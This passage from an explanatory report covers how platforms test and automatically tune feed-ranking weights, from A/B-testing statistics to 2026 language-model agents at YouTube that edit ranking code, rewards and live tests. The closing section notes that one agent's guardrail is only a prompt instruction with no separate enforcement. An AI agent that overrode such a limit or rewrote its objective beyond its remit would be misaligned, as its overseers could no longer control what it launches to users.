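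Under Meta's settlement, an independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, internal documents and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that whistleblowers regard the auditor as a key part of the settlement. However, the auditor only checks whether Meta keeps to the agreed terms and does not assess whether its next ranking change is safe. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute warned that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

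None of the terms that Bansal and Hendrix describe prevents Meta from using engagement to choose between versions of its default feed. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, also noted that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place. Two months later, nearly all the state attorneys general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year, and also before deploying any functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessments must cover risks including those to elections, children and mental well-being, and must consider how recommendation systems contribute. The company must then take reasonable measures against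 the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission enforces these rules and can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The company carries out the assessment itself. The law gives neither the Commission nor anyone else outside the company an ordinary veto over a launch, but it lets the Commission punish a company that launches without a proper assessment. Meta apparently took this into account in its 2025 plan for automated reviews, which left decisions about products and data in the EU with its European headquarters in Ireland.

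In April 2024 the Commission used the pre-launch rule against TikTok and in effect stopped a feature designed to increase engagement, though only after it had launched. TikTok had introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos and liking posts. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

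That feature was new and easy to identify. Small changes to ranking weights may have no "critical impact" individually, and a company could release hundreds of them without triggering a special assessment. The annual assessment would probably catch their combined effect only if the company had kept a long holdout.

The Commission has been slow to enforce the Act against ranking itself. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected this. The EU's latest accusation against Meta concerns fraudulent advertising (*EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users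 from scam ads*, Digital Journal, 3 December 2026).

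## Whether experiments displace human judgement

A reviewer who can stop a launch still has to decide when to do so, which is hardest when the test went well and the objection rests on judgement. Advocates of experiments think the test result should usually decide, because people are poor at predicting which changes will work. Critics think a company run this way gradually stops listening to objections it cannot measure.

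### How often good ideas fail

Advocates of experiments say that without data, the decision falls to the "HiPPO", the highest-paid person's opinion. An A/B test can show that a junior engineer's idea works better than a vice-president's. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020), which draws on experience at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, reports that about two-thirds of promising ideas failed to improve the metrics they were meant to improve, and that the figure was 80–90% at search engines. Staff also overlooked good ideas. At Bing, they gave a low rating to a simple change to advertisement titles that took days to code and turned out to be worth more than $100 million a year.

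Many of the failed ideas did harm. In slides on Microsoft's experiments, Dmitriev (2016) reported that a third of ideas made things significantly better, a third made no significant difference and a third made things significantly worse.

Marissa Mayer, a Google executive until 2012, reported a much higher success rate for her own ideas. List Apart's *There Is No Data vs. Intuition* quotes her as saying that the data supported three out of four, or four out of five, of the changes she proposed. She may have had better ideas than most people, or remembered her successes better than her failures. She may also have counted a change as supported if the test found no harm, a standard that two-thirds of ideas at Microsoft met.

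*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collected estimates of success rates and calculated how many statistically significant gains would be false.

| Company | Ideas that succeed | Significant gains that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Google Ads, Netflix, Booking.com | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% |

To see where the last column comes from, suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements and the rest do nothing. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the company finds 80 of them. About 22 of the 900 useless ideas (2.5%) will also show a significant gain by luck, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes are false.

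The success rates are rough, because the companies may count successes differently, but they are low enough to make a strong case against launching ideas untested. They provide less support for launching whatever tests well, because when fewer ideas work, a larger share of the apparent successes are false. The rates also measure how well people who propose a change predict its effect on a metric. People who object to a change usually make a different prediction, often about something the company does not measure, and the rates do not show how often those predictions are right.

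### The 41 shades of blue

Critics argue that people can more easily make a case for what a company measures than for what it doesn't. If the company also promotes staff for improving metrics, these critics say, staff will come to treat the metrics as the goal, and objections without numbers to support them will be overruled.

The best-known account of experiments displacing judgement comes from Douglas Bowman, who joined Google as its first visual designer when the company was seven years old. In *Goodbye, Google* (2009), a post on his blog, Stopdesign, he explained why he was leaving after almost three years. A team that could not decide between two blues was testing 41 shades between them. Colleagues had asked him to prove his case in a debate over whether a border should be 3, 4 or 5 pixels wide. He wrote that data "becomes a crutch for every decision" and keeps a company from making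 daring ones.

Other accounts from Google support parts of the story. Stevens (2008) described a "data-driven engineering approach" at Google, where the design team belonged to the engineering organisation. According to Imperial College London's *Speeding up the web and finding the right shade of blue*, a Google vice-president confirmed that the company had tried more than forty shades of blue to find the one that made users click through fastest. Irene Au, Google's director of user experience, defended the approach in TechRadar's *The secrets of Google's design team* as "a culture of experimentation". She said Google often tests designs in experiments and uses the results to make decisions.

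Kohavi and colleagues, including Diane Tang, who worked at Google, valued the changes to Google's colour scheme at over $200 million a year. That figure may be too high because of the winner's curse. If all 41 shades had worked equally well, the best one would still have looked about 2.2 standard errors better than average, so a reliable estimate would require a fresh test of the winner. Even with an exact figure, Google would only know which blue to use. Bowman complained that such debates took time from more interesting design problems, and a test of shades cannot estimate what a redesign would have been worth.

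Bowman's account is good evidence that a designer at Google had to justify his judgement with data even on tiny questions, but weak evidence that this harmed the company. He admitted that he could not point to financial failure or a loss of users, and that he "can't fault Google" for relying on data.

A company can also reduce the disadvantage of unmeasured things by starting to measure them, as Google does with its quality raters. But more measurement helps little if it doesn't influence the decision. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft compute over 1,000 metrics for each experiment, but they use most of them to work out why something happened and judge success by a few.

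### Promotion and pay

The claim that platforms promote people for moving metrics is plausible but poorly documented. Kohavi and colleagues describe how teams' goals change as a company adopts experiments. Instead of aiming to ship a certain feature by a certain date, a team aims to improve the "overall evaluation criterion", the agreed measure of success, by a certain percentage over the next year. YouTube put Goodrow's name beside a bar showing progress towards a billion hours. A manager would naturally consider such results when deciding on a promotion, but this is an inference from the goals rather than from records of who was promoted and why.

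Krieger said Meta judged product managers and engineers partly on how quickly they launched. This would encourage them to resist long tests as well as qualitative objections, since both could delay a launch.

Standard economic theory predicts that if an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to observe, workers will neglect the rest. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, point out that designing pay is especially complex when some parts of a job are hard to observe. Some effects of a launch are hard to observe too, but a company can also pay people for things other than the easily observed effects, so the theory doesn't show what platforms reward.

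### When the measure becomes the goal

There is better evidence that people confuse measures with goals, a mistake accounting researchers call surrogation. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers adopts a survey score to represent satisfaction, then acts as though the score were the goal. The manager may lose sight of the difference without being dishonest or even ambitious.

In two experiments, *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found that managers were more prone to this tendency when their pay depended on a single measure of a goal than when it depended on several. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who had helped to select the strategy were less prone to it.

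The first result conflicts with common advice about A/B tests. Kohavi and colleagues recommend a small set of key metrics, "ideally a single" one, and *Introduction and Motivation* also recommends one, possibly a weighted combination of several. A single metric makes false successes less likely, but people who see one number every week may more easily forget what it leaves out. The experiments did not test a weighted combination, which might prevent this if the team still discusses its components but might not if the team looks only at the total.

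The second result suggests that engineers who inherit a metric, as Covington's team did at YouTube, are at greater risk than the people who chose it. But people who help choose a metric are still at risk. Goodrow proposed watch time himself, and in 2026 he was still defending the billion-hour goal as a measure of value.

These experiments concerned managers' pay, not launch reviews, so they do not establish how strong the effect is at a platform. They do show that the confusion occurs and depends on how a company sets its goals, so the company can reduce it.

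### Do objections without numbers lose?

Some experiments have clearly displaced human judgement. YouTube turned down Zunger's proposal on borderline videos, and OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. But successful objections leave fewer traces, because most of the known cases come from leaks, lawsuits and former employees, and people have little reason to leak a memo about a harmful launch that a colleague talked the team out of. We therefore cannot tell from the published cases how often objectors lose.

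Research at Facebook provides some evidence that experiments do not fully displace human judgement. Letham and colleagues developed software that searches for the best settings of a system, and used it in dozens of live optimisations. The software could also have chosen the final settings by a fixed rule, but they report that teams "often prefer to manually select the best point" when the choice can have long-lasting effects. The teams relied on their own understanding of the trade-offs between the objective, the constraints and the uncertainty.

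People at a company with one of the largest testing programmes were therefore still using judgement, but mostly to weigh measured quantities against each other. A team's decision to accept slightly fewer comments for faster loading is little evidence of how it would respond to a colleague who thinks the feed is becoming crueller. YouTube's policy against tabloid videos is a better example, because staff kept it while the only reported metric was falling.

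### Firms that adopted testing

If testing crowded out judgement, firms that adopted testing might become timid and produce fewer new things. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) followed 35,918 technology start-ups for 173 weeks from 2015 to 2018. It used records of the software on each start-up's website to see when the firm adopted an A/B testing tool.

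Firms with such tools had 280% more page views than firms without them, mostly because more successful firms were more likely to adopt testing. Comparing each firm with itself at other times reduced the difference to 46%. Allowing for other software the firm had adopted reduced it to about 12%, and also allowing for the firm's existing growth trend reduced it to 8.5%.

*Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), the later published version, reports a much larger improvement of 30% to 100% after a year. Firms chose whether and when to adopt, and the estimate depends on how the researchers account for this. Critics also distrust metrics like page views, so a rise in them cannot show that users were better off.

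The findings on new products bear more directly on Bowman's fear. In the 2019 version, firms that adopted testing launched new products at a 9% to 18% higher rate. They were also more likely to have weeks with over 100,000 page views and weeks with none, which suggests they were doing more than making small, safe improvements. Start-ups whose founders had worked at other start-ups seemed to benefit more from testing, although the evidence was modest. People can only test the ideas they come up with, so experience may make testing more valuable.

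A start-up looking for its first customers has more reason to try something bold than Google did in 2009, so Bowman may still have been right about Google. In any case, most firms have hardly begun to rely on experiments. Only about 17% of the start-ups used an A/B testing tool at any point, and *Experimentation and Performance in Advertising*, by Runge, Geinitz and Ejdemyr, found that adoption was also far from complete among large advertisers on Facebook.

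### When an objection should outweigh a good test

A test that measured something well should normally settle disagreements about it. For example, a large experiment can check a designer's prediction that a three-pixel border will attract more clicks. An objection deserves more weight when it concerns something the test could not detect, such as regret that builds up over months or publishers changing what they write.

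Judgement can also show that a result is wrong. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test of two landing pages in which 3 of 82 visitors took the desired action on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one, a gain of 337% with a reported p-value of 0.009. But Kohavi and his two colleagues had been involved in tens of thousands of tests and had never seen a gain close to that size. They calculated that the test had only about a 3% chance of detecting a more realistic gain of 10%. Even at Microsoft's success rate, a significant result from such a weak test would be false 63% of the time. Here, advocates of experiments rightly used their experience to reject a result that looked good.

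For a harm that the test could not measure, the decision depends on the stakes and on how often similar objections prove right. Suppose a good launch is worth *g*, a harmful one costs *L*, and a fraction *p* of similar objections are correct. Stopping the launch is better on average if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

If the harm would be ten times the gain, the company should stop whenever more than one in eleven such objections is correct. For *g*, the company should use the expected true gain, discounted for the winner's curse.

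A reviewer's objections can therefore be worth heeding even if most of them are wrong. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 changes with good test results are harmful, and a reviewer objects to half of the harmful ones and 5% of the others. The reviewer then makes 10 correct objections and 49 mistaken ones. About 17% of the objections are correct, which is enough to justify stopping a launch if the harm would be ten times the gain, but not if the harm would be no larger than the gain.

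If the objector can say what they expect to go wrong and when, the company can often extend the test and measure it, which is less drastic than launching or stopping.

### Keeping a record of objections

To estimate *p*, a company has to record each objection, and what the objector expects to happen, before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise people will remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

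Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) scored AI forecasts in *Squoosh Bench* using a method that would also work for human objectors. Their company's model simulated 1,000 shoppers on each version of a web page to predict the results of 318 past A/B tests. It predicted 84% of them correctly, compared with 43% for a rule that always predicted a win for the new version. The new version won in 118 of the 126 tests where the model favoured it, and in 19 of the other tests. The company evaluated its own product, and does not know how many of the sites also appeared in the model's training data.

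A model's good record on one product may not carry over to another. New versions won 43% of these tests, far more than at the platforms in the table above. If only 10% of new versions were real winners and the model's error rates stayed the same, only 68% of the versions it picked as winners would be real ones.

Pasula and colleagues suggest that a team record its forecasts before a live test and also test some of the ideas it expects to fail. Objections need testing too, because if every objection stops a launch, the company never finds out which ones were mistaken. When the feared harm is mild and reversible, the company could release some disputed changes to a small group of users and track the effects for several months. It would also need to track some undisputed launches to find harms that nobody predicted.

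The company also has to judge the outcome by something other than the launch metric. If a reviewer warns that a change will increase watch time by making people watch things they regret, a rise in watch time does not refute the warning. Later surveys, complaints or independent ratings would be a fairer test.

A record of how often reviewers' objections prove correct takes time to become useful. If 7 out of 40 objections prove correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 32%. A company could conclude that these objections deserve attention when the possible harm is much larger than the gain, but it could not yet tell which reviewer has the best judgement.

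## Automatic tuning of ranking weights

Engineers long tuned ranking weights by picking a few promising values and testing them. Several platforms now use software to choose which weights to test next, and in some systems the software also puts the best ones into use. People still decide what the software should maximise and which metrics it must protect.

### Why engineers set weights by hand

A team can't calculate in advance how many likes a comment should be worth, so it has to test different weights on live users. Each test may take a week or longer, according to Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018). Engineers could therefore test only a few values, which they chose from experience. The weights also reflect business decisions. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, call the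 weights and rules behind Facebook's feed its "value model" and describe it as a convenient way to balance competing objectives.

Weights set by hand go out of date. LinkedIn's engineers had to run new tests whenever the company added a type of content or updated a prediction model (Gupta and Ouyang, *Rise of the Machines*, 2020). Even retraining the same model can shift the best weight, because training is partly random (KDnuggets, *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking*). *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, a Pinterest paper (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), reports that tuning is still largely manual and often takes weeks to months.

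Trying every combination of weights is impractical. With ten possible values per weight, four weights have 10,000 combinations and six have a million. *Online Article Ranking as a Constrained, Dynamic, Multi-Objective Optimization Problem* (Balasubramanian and Mehdad, 2017) describes a news site that scored articles with four weights, for freshness, views, likes and comments. The site searched a grid of possible values using data from a small group of users, who got worse rankings during the search.

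### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings with few tests. It works as follows:

1. Test a small batch of settings spread across the allowed range.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction, and the uncertainty of that prediction, for every possible setting.
3. Calculate the expected improvement of untested settings over the best one so far.
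4. Test the settings with the highest expected improvement, then return to step 2.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings have similar effects. For a single weight, a common formula for the covariance between the effects of two values, *x* and *x*′, is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *τ*² × exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2*ℓ*²)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of true effects, and *ℓ* sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Suppose one test at *x*₁ shows a gain of *d* with standard error *s*, and the model expected no gain beforehand. Its prediction for any other value *x* is then

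predicted gain = *d* × *k*(*x*, *x*₁) / (*τ*² + *s*²)

variance = *τ*² − *k*(*x*, *x*₁)² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

If *d* is 0.5%, *s* is 0.1% and *τ* is 0.3%, the model predicts a gain of 0.45% at the tested value, with an uncertainty of 0.09%. At a distance *ℓ* from the tested value, it predicts 0.27%, with an uncertainty of 0.25%. At the tested value, the model multiplies *d* by *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²), which is exactly the correction for the winner's curse. A Gaussian process therefore corrects for lucky results automatically, provided its estimates of *τ* and *s* are right.

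With several tests and several weights, the calculation uses matrices but works the same way. In one of Facebook's tuning experiments, Letham and Bakshy fitted a Gaussian process to 64 live tests of nine parameters. When they left out each test in turn, the model accurately predicted that test's result from the other 63.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best gain so far is *f*\*, and the model predicts a gain of *μ* with uncertainty *σ*, then

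expected improvement = (*μ* − *f*\*) × Φ(*z*) + *σ* × φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *f*\*) / *σ*

Φ(*z*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *z*, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*. The first term gives weight to high predictions, and the second gives weight to uncertainty, because an uncertain setting might turn out to be very good.

A constraint, such as a floor on a guardrail metric, is easy to add. The software fits another Gaussian process to the guardrail metric and multiplies each setting's expected improvement by the probability that the metric stays above the floor. The table shows two invented settings, assuming the best gain so far is 0.50%.

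| Setting | Predicted gain | Uncertainty | Expected improvement | Chance of meeting the constraint | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55% | 0.05% | 0.054% | 95% | 0.051% |
| B | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.076% | 50% | 0.038% |

Without the constraint, the software would test B next, although it predicts that B is worse than the current best. With the constraint, it would test A.

These formulas assume that the software knows the true gain of the best setting and which settings meet the constraint. A/B tests are too noisy for that. Letham and colleagues solved this by drawing many sets of possible true values that fit the test results. They calculate the expected improvement for each set as if its values were exact, and then take the average:

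expected improvement with noise ≈ (EI₁ + EI₂ + … + EI*ₙ*) / *n*

In simulations, this worked better than using the model's best estimates alone. The simpler method tended to propose clusters of settings that had good objective values but might not meet the constraint.

### Facebook's test and the constraint boundary

Letham and colleagues used this method in a Facebook experiment that varied six parameters of the content-gathering system. Such systems have parameters for how many items to retrieve at each stage and how to value different items. The experiment tested 34 combinations of parameter values. The first batch had 31 combinations spread across the range, and the algorithm then chose three more.

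The correlation between the objective and the constraint metric was about −0.78. The algorithm proposed settings that put the constraint metric near the limit of what was acceptable. One of them met the constraint and produced a significantly higher objective than the existing setting or any setting in the first batch. The published results are rescaled, so they do not show how large the gain was.

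The best setting normally lies near the boundary. Suppose each unit of a weight raises comments by 2% and lowers satisfaction by 0.5%, and the guardrail allows satisfaction to fall by 1%. At a weight of 1, satisfaction has fallen by only 0.5%, so the software can still gain comments by raising the weight. It stops at 2, where satisfaction has fallen by the full 1%. More generally, a setting that leaves some of the allowance unused can be the best only if no small change would improve the objective, which would make it a peak even without the guardrail. When two metrics conflict, the objective's peak often lies beyond the limit.

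An effective automatic optimiser will use nearly all of the loss that a guardrail allows, whereas engineers who tune by hand may leave part of it unused, out of caution or because they never find the limit. If a team allows a 1% drop in satisfaction because it sounds small, satisfaction will probably fall by about 1%, even if a 0.5% drop would have been too much. If the team then repeated the tuning from each new version, the losses would add up. Because of noise, a setting that the model predicts will land exactly on the limit also has an even chance of breaking it.

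The optimiser does not protect metrics that have no constraint. *BONSAI* (Daulton, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which standard Bayesian optimisation often pushes parameters that hardly matter to their highest or lowest allowed value. Expected improvement, a score for choosing the next test, favours uncertainty, which tends to be greatest at the edges of the search range, so such a move can look slightly worthwhile. But each changed parameter gives reviewers more to check, including possible effects on guardrails that were not given to the software. *BONSAI* returns a parameter to its existing value unless changing it raises the score enough. In experiments, this greatly reduced the number of changes with little loss of performance.

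### Continuous tuning at LinkedIn

*Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018) describes how LinkedIn let an algorithm set the ranking weights of its live feed. The algorithm maximised "viral actions", the share of feed visits in which a member liked, commented on or shared something. Two other metrics, active use of the feed and job applications, could each fall by no more than 1%.

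The algorithm used Thompson sampling instead of expected improvement. Thompson sampling draws one possible curve at random from the Gaussian process and picks the setting where that curve peaks, so settings that are more likely to be the best reach more members. The system updated the probabilities every hour and assigned settings by member ID, so that a member's feed stayed consistent when they refreshed the page. It also tried some settings entirely at random. In one example, the search seemed to be settling after 15 rounds, but another random sample led to a better peak.

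LinkedIn reported that a setting the algorithm found in 36 hours achieved better trade-offs than the best one from seven days of tuning by hand. It said it had "completely eliminated the laborious manual tuning". This saves engineers' time, but an hourly update can only respond to what members do almost immediately, so it misses the same slow effects as a short A/B test.

This system also makes testing and launching harder to tell apart, because members receive new weights as the probabilities change, without a meeting to approve each setting. Gupta and Ouyang subtitled their talk on LinkedIn's tuning "Removing the Human-in-the-loop", and listed the feed, advertisements, notifications and "People You May Know" among the products that used it. But people still set the objectives and limits. For notifications, the system maximised visits while keeping clicks above one threshold and the number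 of notifications below another. According to the slides, LinkedIn chose the constraint thresholds "to allow for a small drop".

### Adding simulations to live tests

Tuning more weights at once normally requires more live tests. Letham and Bakshy reduced the number of tests by adding a simulator, which replays users' visits with different weights and uses Facebook's existing prediction models to estimate totals such as the number of comments. The simulator was too inaccurate to replace live tests. It tended to overestimate the effects of changing the weights, especially for weights far from the current ones, probably because it did not account for people's limited time and attention.

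They therefore modelled the simulated and live results together. Suppose *e*(*n*) is the prediction error after *n* live tests, and *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and live results. With *m* simulations as well, the error is at least

*ρ*² × *e*(*n* + *m*) + (1 − *ρ*²) × *e*(*n*)

A simulation is as useful as a live test when the correlation *ρ* is 1 and useless when it is 0. For one metric with a high correlation, 2 live tests and 90 simulations gave better predictions than 18 live tests alone. For one with a low correlation, simulations did not help until there were at least 5 live tests.

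In one experiment, Facebook tuned 13 parameters with 160 simulated settings and only 40 live tests, subject to three constraints. Engineers had already tuned the existing setting by hand, and in the first batch of 20 live tests, no setting that met the constraints beat it. The algorithm then found significantly better ones. A larger share of the later settings also met the constraints, so users in those tests had a better experience. The last batch improved on the one before by moving closer to the constraint limits.

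Letham and Bakshy give "a measure of meaningful interactions" as an example of an objective, citing Facebook's 2018 change to its feed, but they do not say whether any of their experiments used it. An optimiser set to maximise Facebook's measure, MSI, would search for the weights that produced the most points, so it could increase quarrels more efficiently than an engineer. Constraints would help only if they were based on a measure of quarrels or something closely related.

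*Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) notes that decision-makers generally want to optimise long-term effects. But Bayesian optimisation needs several rounds of experiments, so measuring long-term effects takes even longer than it does with a single A/B test. Four rounds of three months each would take a year.

### Learning trade-offs from people's choices

An optimiser needs to know how much of one metric is worth giving up for another, and people often cannot write this down as a formula. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, suggest asking them to compare possible results instead. For example, a data scientist might choose between 1% more comments with 0.3% lower satisfaction, and 0.4% more comments with no loss. The software fits a Gaussian process to the answers to estimate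 how much the person values each outcome. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the values of two outcomes, then

chance of choosing outcome 1 = Φ((*g*₁ − *g*₂) / (√2 × *λ*))

The parameter *λ* allows for inconsistent answers. If the first outcome is worth 1 unit more than the second and *λ* is 1, the model gives a 76% probability that the person will choose the first.

The outcomes can be hypothetical, so the person can answer many questions without waiting for live tests. The software then runs the tests most likely to produce results the person would like. At the end, the person sees the results of every test and picks the best one. This worked well in simulations, including one of vehicle design, but Lin and colleagues did not try it on a live ranking system. It would also leave out anything not on the list of metrics, and it learns the data scientist's preferences, not the users'.

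Pinterest shows decision-makers a curve of possible trade-offs instead. The system described by Zhou and colleagues chooses weights separately for each request, such as when a user opens the home feed. It controls two weights, one for saving a post and one for seeing posts related to another post. Each has seven possible values, which makes 49 combinations, and the other weights stay fixed. A model trained on randomly chosen weights predicts both results for each combination, and the system picks the one with the highest

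*α* × (predicted views of related posts) + (1 − *α*) × (predicted saves)

Staff choose *α* by comparing the trade-offs that different values produce on stored data, and they can change it later without retraining the model. In live tests, the system raised successful sessions, one of Pinterest's main engagement metrics, by 0.13%. Limiting the system to 49 combinations of weights makes it easier to review, even though different users get different weights.

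### YouTube's learned ranking function

YouTube used to combine the predictions with a hand-designed ranking formula, whose parameters it tuned by Bayesian optimisation. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the formula's replacement, a small neural network that learns how to combine the predictions. The network has roughly 10,000 parameters and trains continuously on the past few days of users' behaviour. Its main objective is long-term satisfaction with what people watch, not watch time.

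The model estimates the chance that a user who looks at a video will click on it, and the chance that the user will give up on the list of recommendations. It also estimates the "lift", which is the future satisfaction expected after a click minus that expected if the user gives up. The score is

score = chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of giving up) × lift

Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the user give up, and a lift of 4. Its score is 2. Another has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of making the user give up, and a lift of 3. Its score is 2.5, so it ranks first.

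The first version raised YouTube's main satisfaction metric by 0.21%, and allowing for users who give up added another 0.66%. Subtracting the value of giving up mattered because a user who leaves one list may find something good elsewhere on YouTube. When the engineers removed this term, satisfaction from the recommendations beside videos rose by 0.2% but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, so an optimiser that measured only those recommendations would have selected the worse version.

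Wu and colleagues also made the weights on secondary objectives adjust automatically. This reduced the effect of one model design change on a secondary objective from 13.15% to 1.46%. For a single constraint protecting a secondary objective, they show that the best weight is either zero or just large enough to meet the constraint exactly, so that it disturbs the main objective as little as possible.

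### Weights that change every day

A later YouTube system applies the same idea to the whole ranking formula. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe software that recalculates weights on a recurring schedule, such as daily. People supply a minimum level for each secondary metric, and the software looks for the smallest weights that satisfy all of them:

minimise *w*₁² + *w*₂² + …, subject to *S*₁ ≥ *ε*₁, *S*₂ ≥ *ε*₂, …

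Here *S*₁ is the estimated level of the first secondary metric and *ε*₁ is its minimum. To make these estimates without a new A/B test, YouTube shows randomly chosen videos in prominent positions for a small share of requests and records what users do. The software groups these videos into pairs and checks which video in each pair a proposed formula would rank higher. If the metric is likes, the estimate is the share of these higher-ranked videos that users liked. Across 100 past A/B tests, the estimates for one metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the live results.

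In a live experiment, the engineers deliberately changed a model in a way that lowered this metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights. Automatic weights prevented most of the drop, but the remaining drop was larger than the change of about 0.8% that ordinary retraining typically causes.

YouTube applies the method to every version in a test as well as to the live system. This makes launch decisions more reliable, because a new version cannot beat the live system simply by letting a secondary metric fall. If the minimum levels stay fixed, the method should also limit how far secondary metrics drift over many launches, even when the loss from each launch would have been too small to detect. But the method does not preserve gains above the minimum. If another change improves a secondary metric, the software can reduce the weight that was keeping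 that metric up, and most of the gain may disappear.

### Which choices people still make

The table shows who makes the main choices in each system.

| System | Objective | Constraints or trade-offs | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Letham and colleagues | People | People | Often people |
| LinkedIn's feed | People | People | Algorithm, updated hourly |
| Facebook, Letham and Bakshy | People | People | Algorithm identifies the best setting tested live |
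| Lin and colleagues | Learned from a person's choices | Learned from the same choices | A person |
| Pinterest | People | People choose *α* | Algorithm, for each request |
| YouTube, Wu and colleagues | People | People, using live tests | Model, after people launch it |
| YouTube, Chang and colleagues | People | People set minimum levels | Algorithm, for example daily |

Newer systems still depend on people in this way. *ReAlign* (2026) learns how much each objective should count during training, but when it ranks items, it uses "manually specified" weights for each objective's business importance. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) has AI agents tune the weights, though its tests still used the platform's main metrics to evaluate them.

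When an algorithm sets the final weights, reviewing each new setting before launch is no longer practical. Reviewers have more influence if they examine the objective and the limits before the search begins. An engineer who loosens a guardrail from 0.5% to 1% changes only one number, but the optimiser may use all of the extra allowance the next day. A company should therefore review such an edit as carefully as a launch, and set each limit at a level it would accept as normal.

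## AI agents that propose and test ranking changes

Bayesian optimisation chooses among settings that people have defined. It can raise the weight of a comment from 10 to 15, but it cannot give long and short comments separate weights until an engineer writes that change. In 2026, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies Kuaishou and NetEase described AI agents that also write such changes. Each agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read the ranking code, edit it, start a training run and read the results.

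### YouTube's two loops

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe agents that improve the ranking of videos on YouTube's watch page, where users play videos. The agents run on Google's Gemini models. They can change the algorithm that trains the ranking model, the model's architecture, and its reward, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. They look for

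the configuration Φ that maximises *M*(*θ*(Φ)), subject to *G*(Φ) ≤ *C*

Φ is everything the agents can change, *θ*(Φ) is the ranking model trained with it, and *M* is YouTube's main business metrics. *G* is resource use, such as computing power for training, and *C* is its limit. People choose *M*. Measuring it on live users takes days or weeks, so the system first screens candidate changes on stored data.

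An offline agent screens changes in a fast loop. It runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs or score finished ones. Each proposal edits around ten lines of a model definition of around a thousand lines, and includes a brief explanation. The agent scores changes to the architecture or the training algorithm by the model's prediction error.

An online agent runs a slower loop once a day. It ranks the candidates, trains the best ones, gives them a share of live traffic, and stops testing any that have dropped too far down the ranking. Its prompt lists guardrails, such as not letting a certain metric rise by more than 1%. This limit is an instruction to a language model, and Wang and colleagues do not describe a separate program that enforces it.

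Both agents share a journal that records every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. The researchers tested how much the journal helped by running the offline search several times with 70 ideas each. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the average error was −0.84 with the full journal and +1.05 without it. With the journal but a smaller language model, it was +0.85, so the journal mattered about as much as the choice of model.

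On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the metric for the watch page. A typical manual launch would beat 50%, so the agents did moderately better than usual. The winner's curse may inflate the agents' results more than the manual ones, because the agents try more candidates. Some manual launches may also have had other purposes, such as reducing borderline content, which would not raise these metrics.

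Six of the agents' seven reported changes significantly raised the watch page's metric, but only four significantly raised the YouTube-wide metric. One architecture change raised the watch page's metric by 0.12%, while its estimated effect on the YouTube-wide metric was −0.02%, which is compatible with no effect. The YouTube-wide metric is the safer guide because YouTube's earlier work on its learned ranking function showed that one part of the site can gain while the site as a whole loses.

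### An agent that rewrites the reward

The reward tells the ranking model which outcomes to aim for. YouTube's existing formula had the form (*A* + *B*) × *C*, and the agent added a new factor:

new reward = *F* × (*A* + *B*) × *C*

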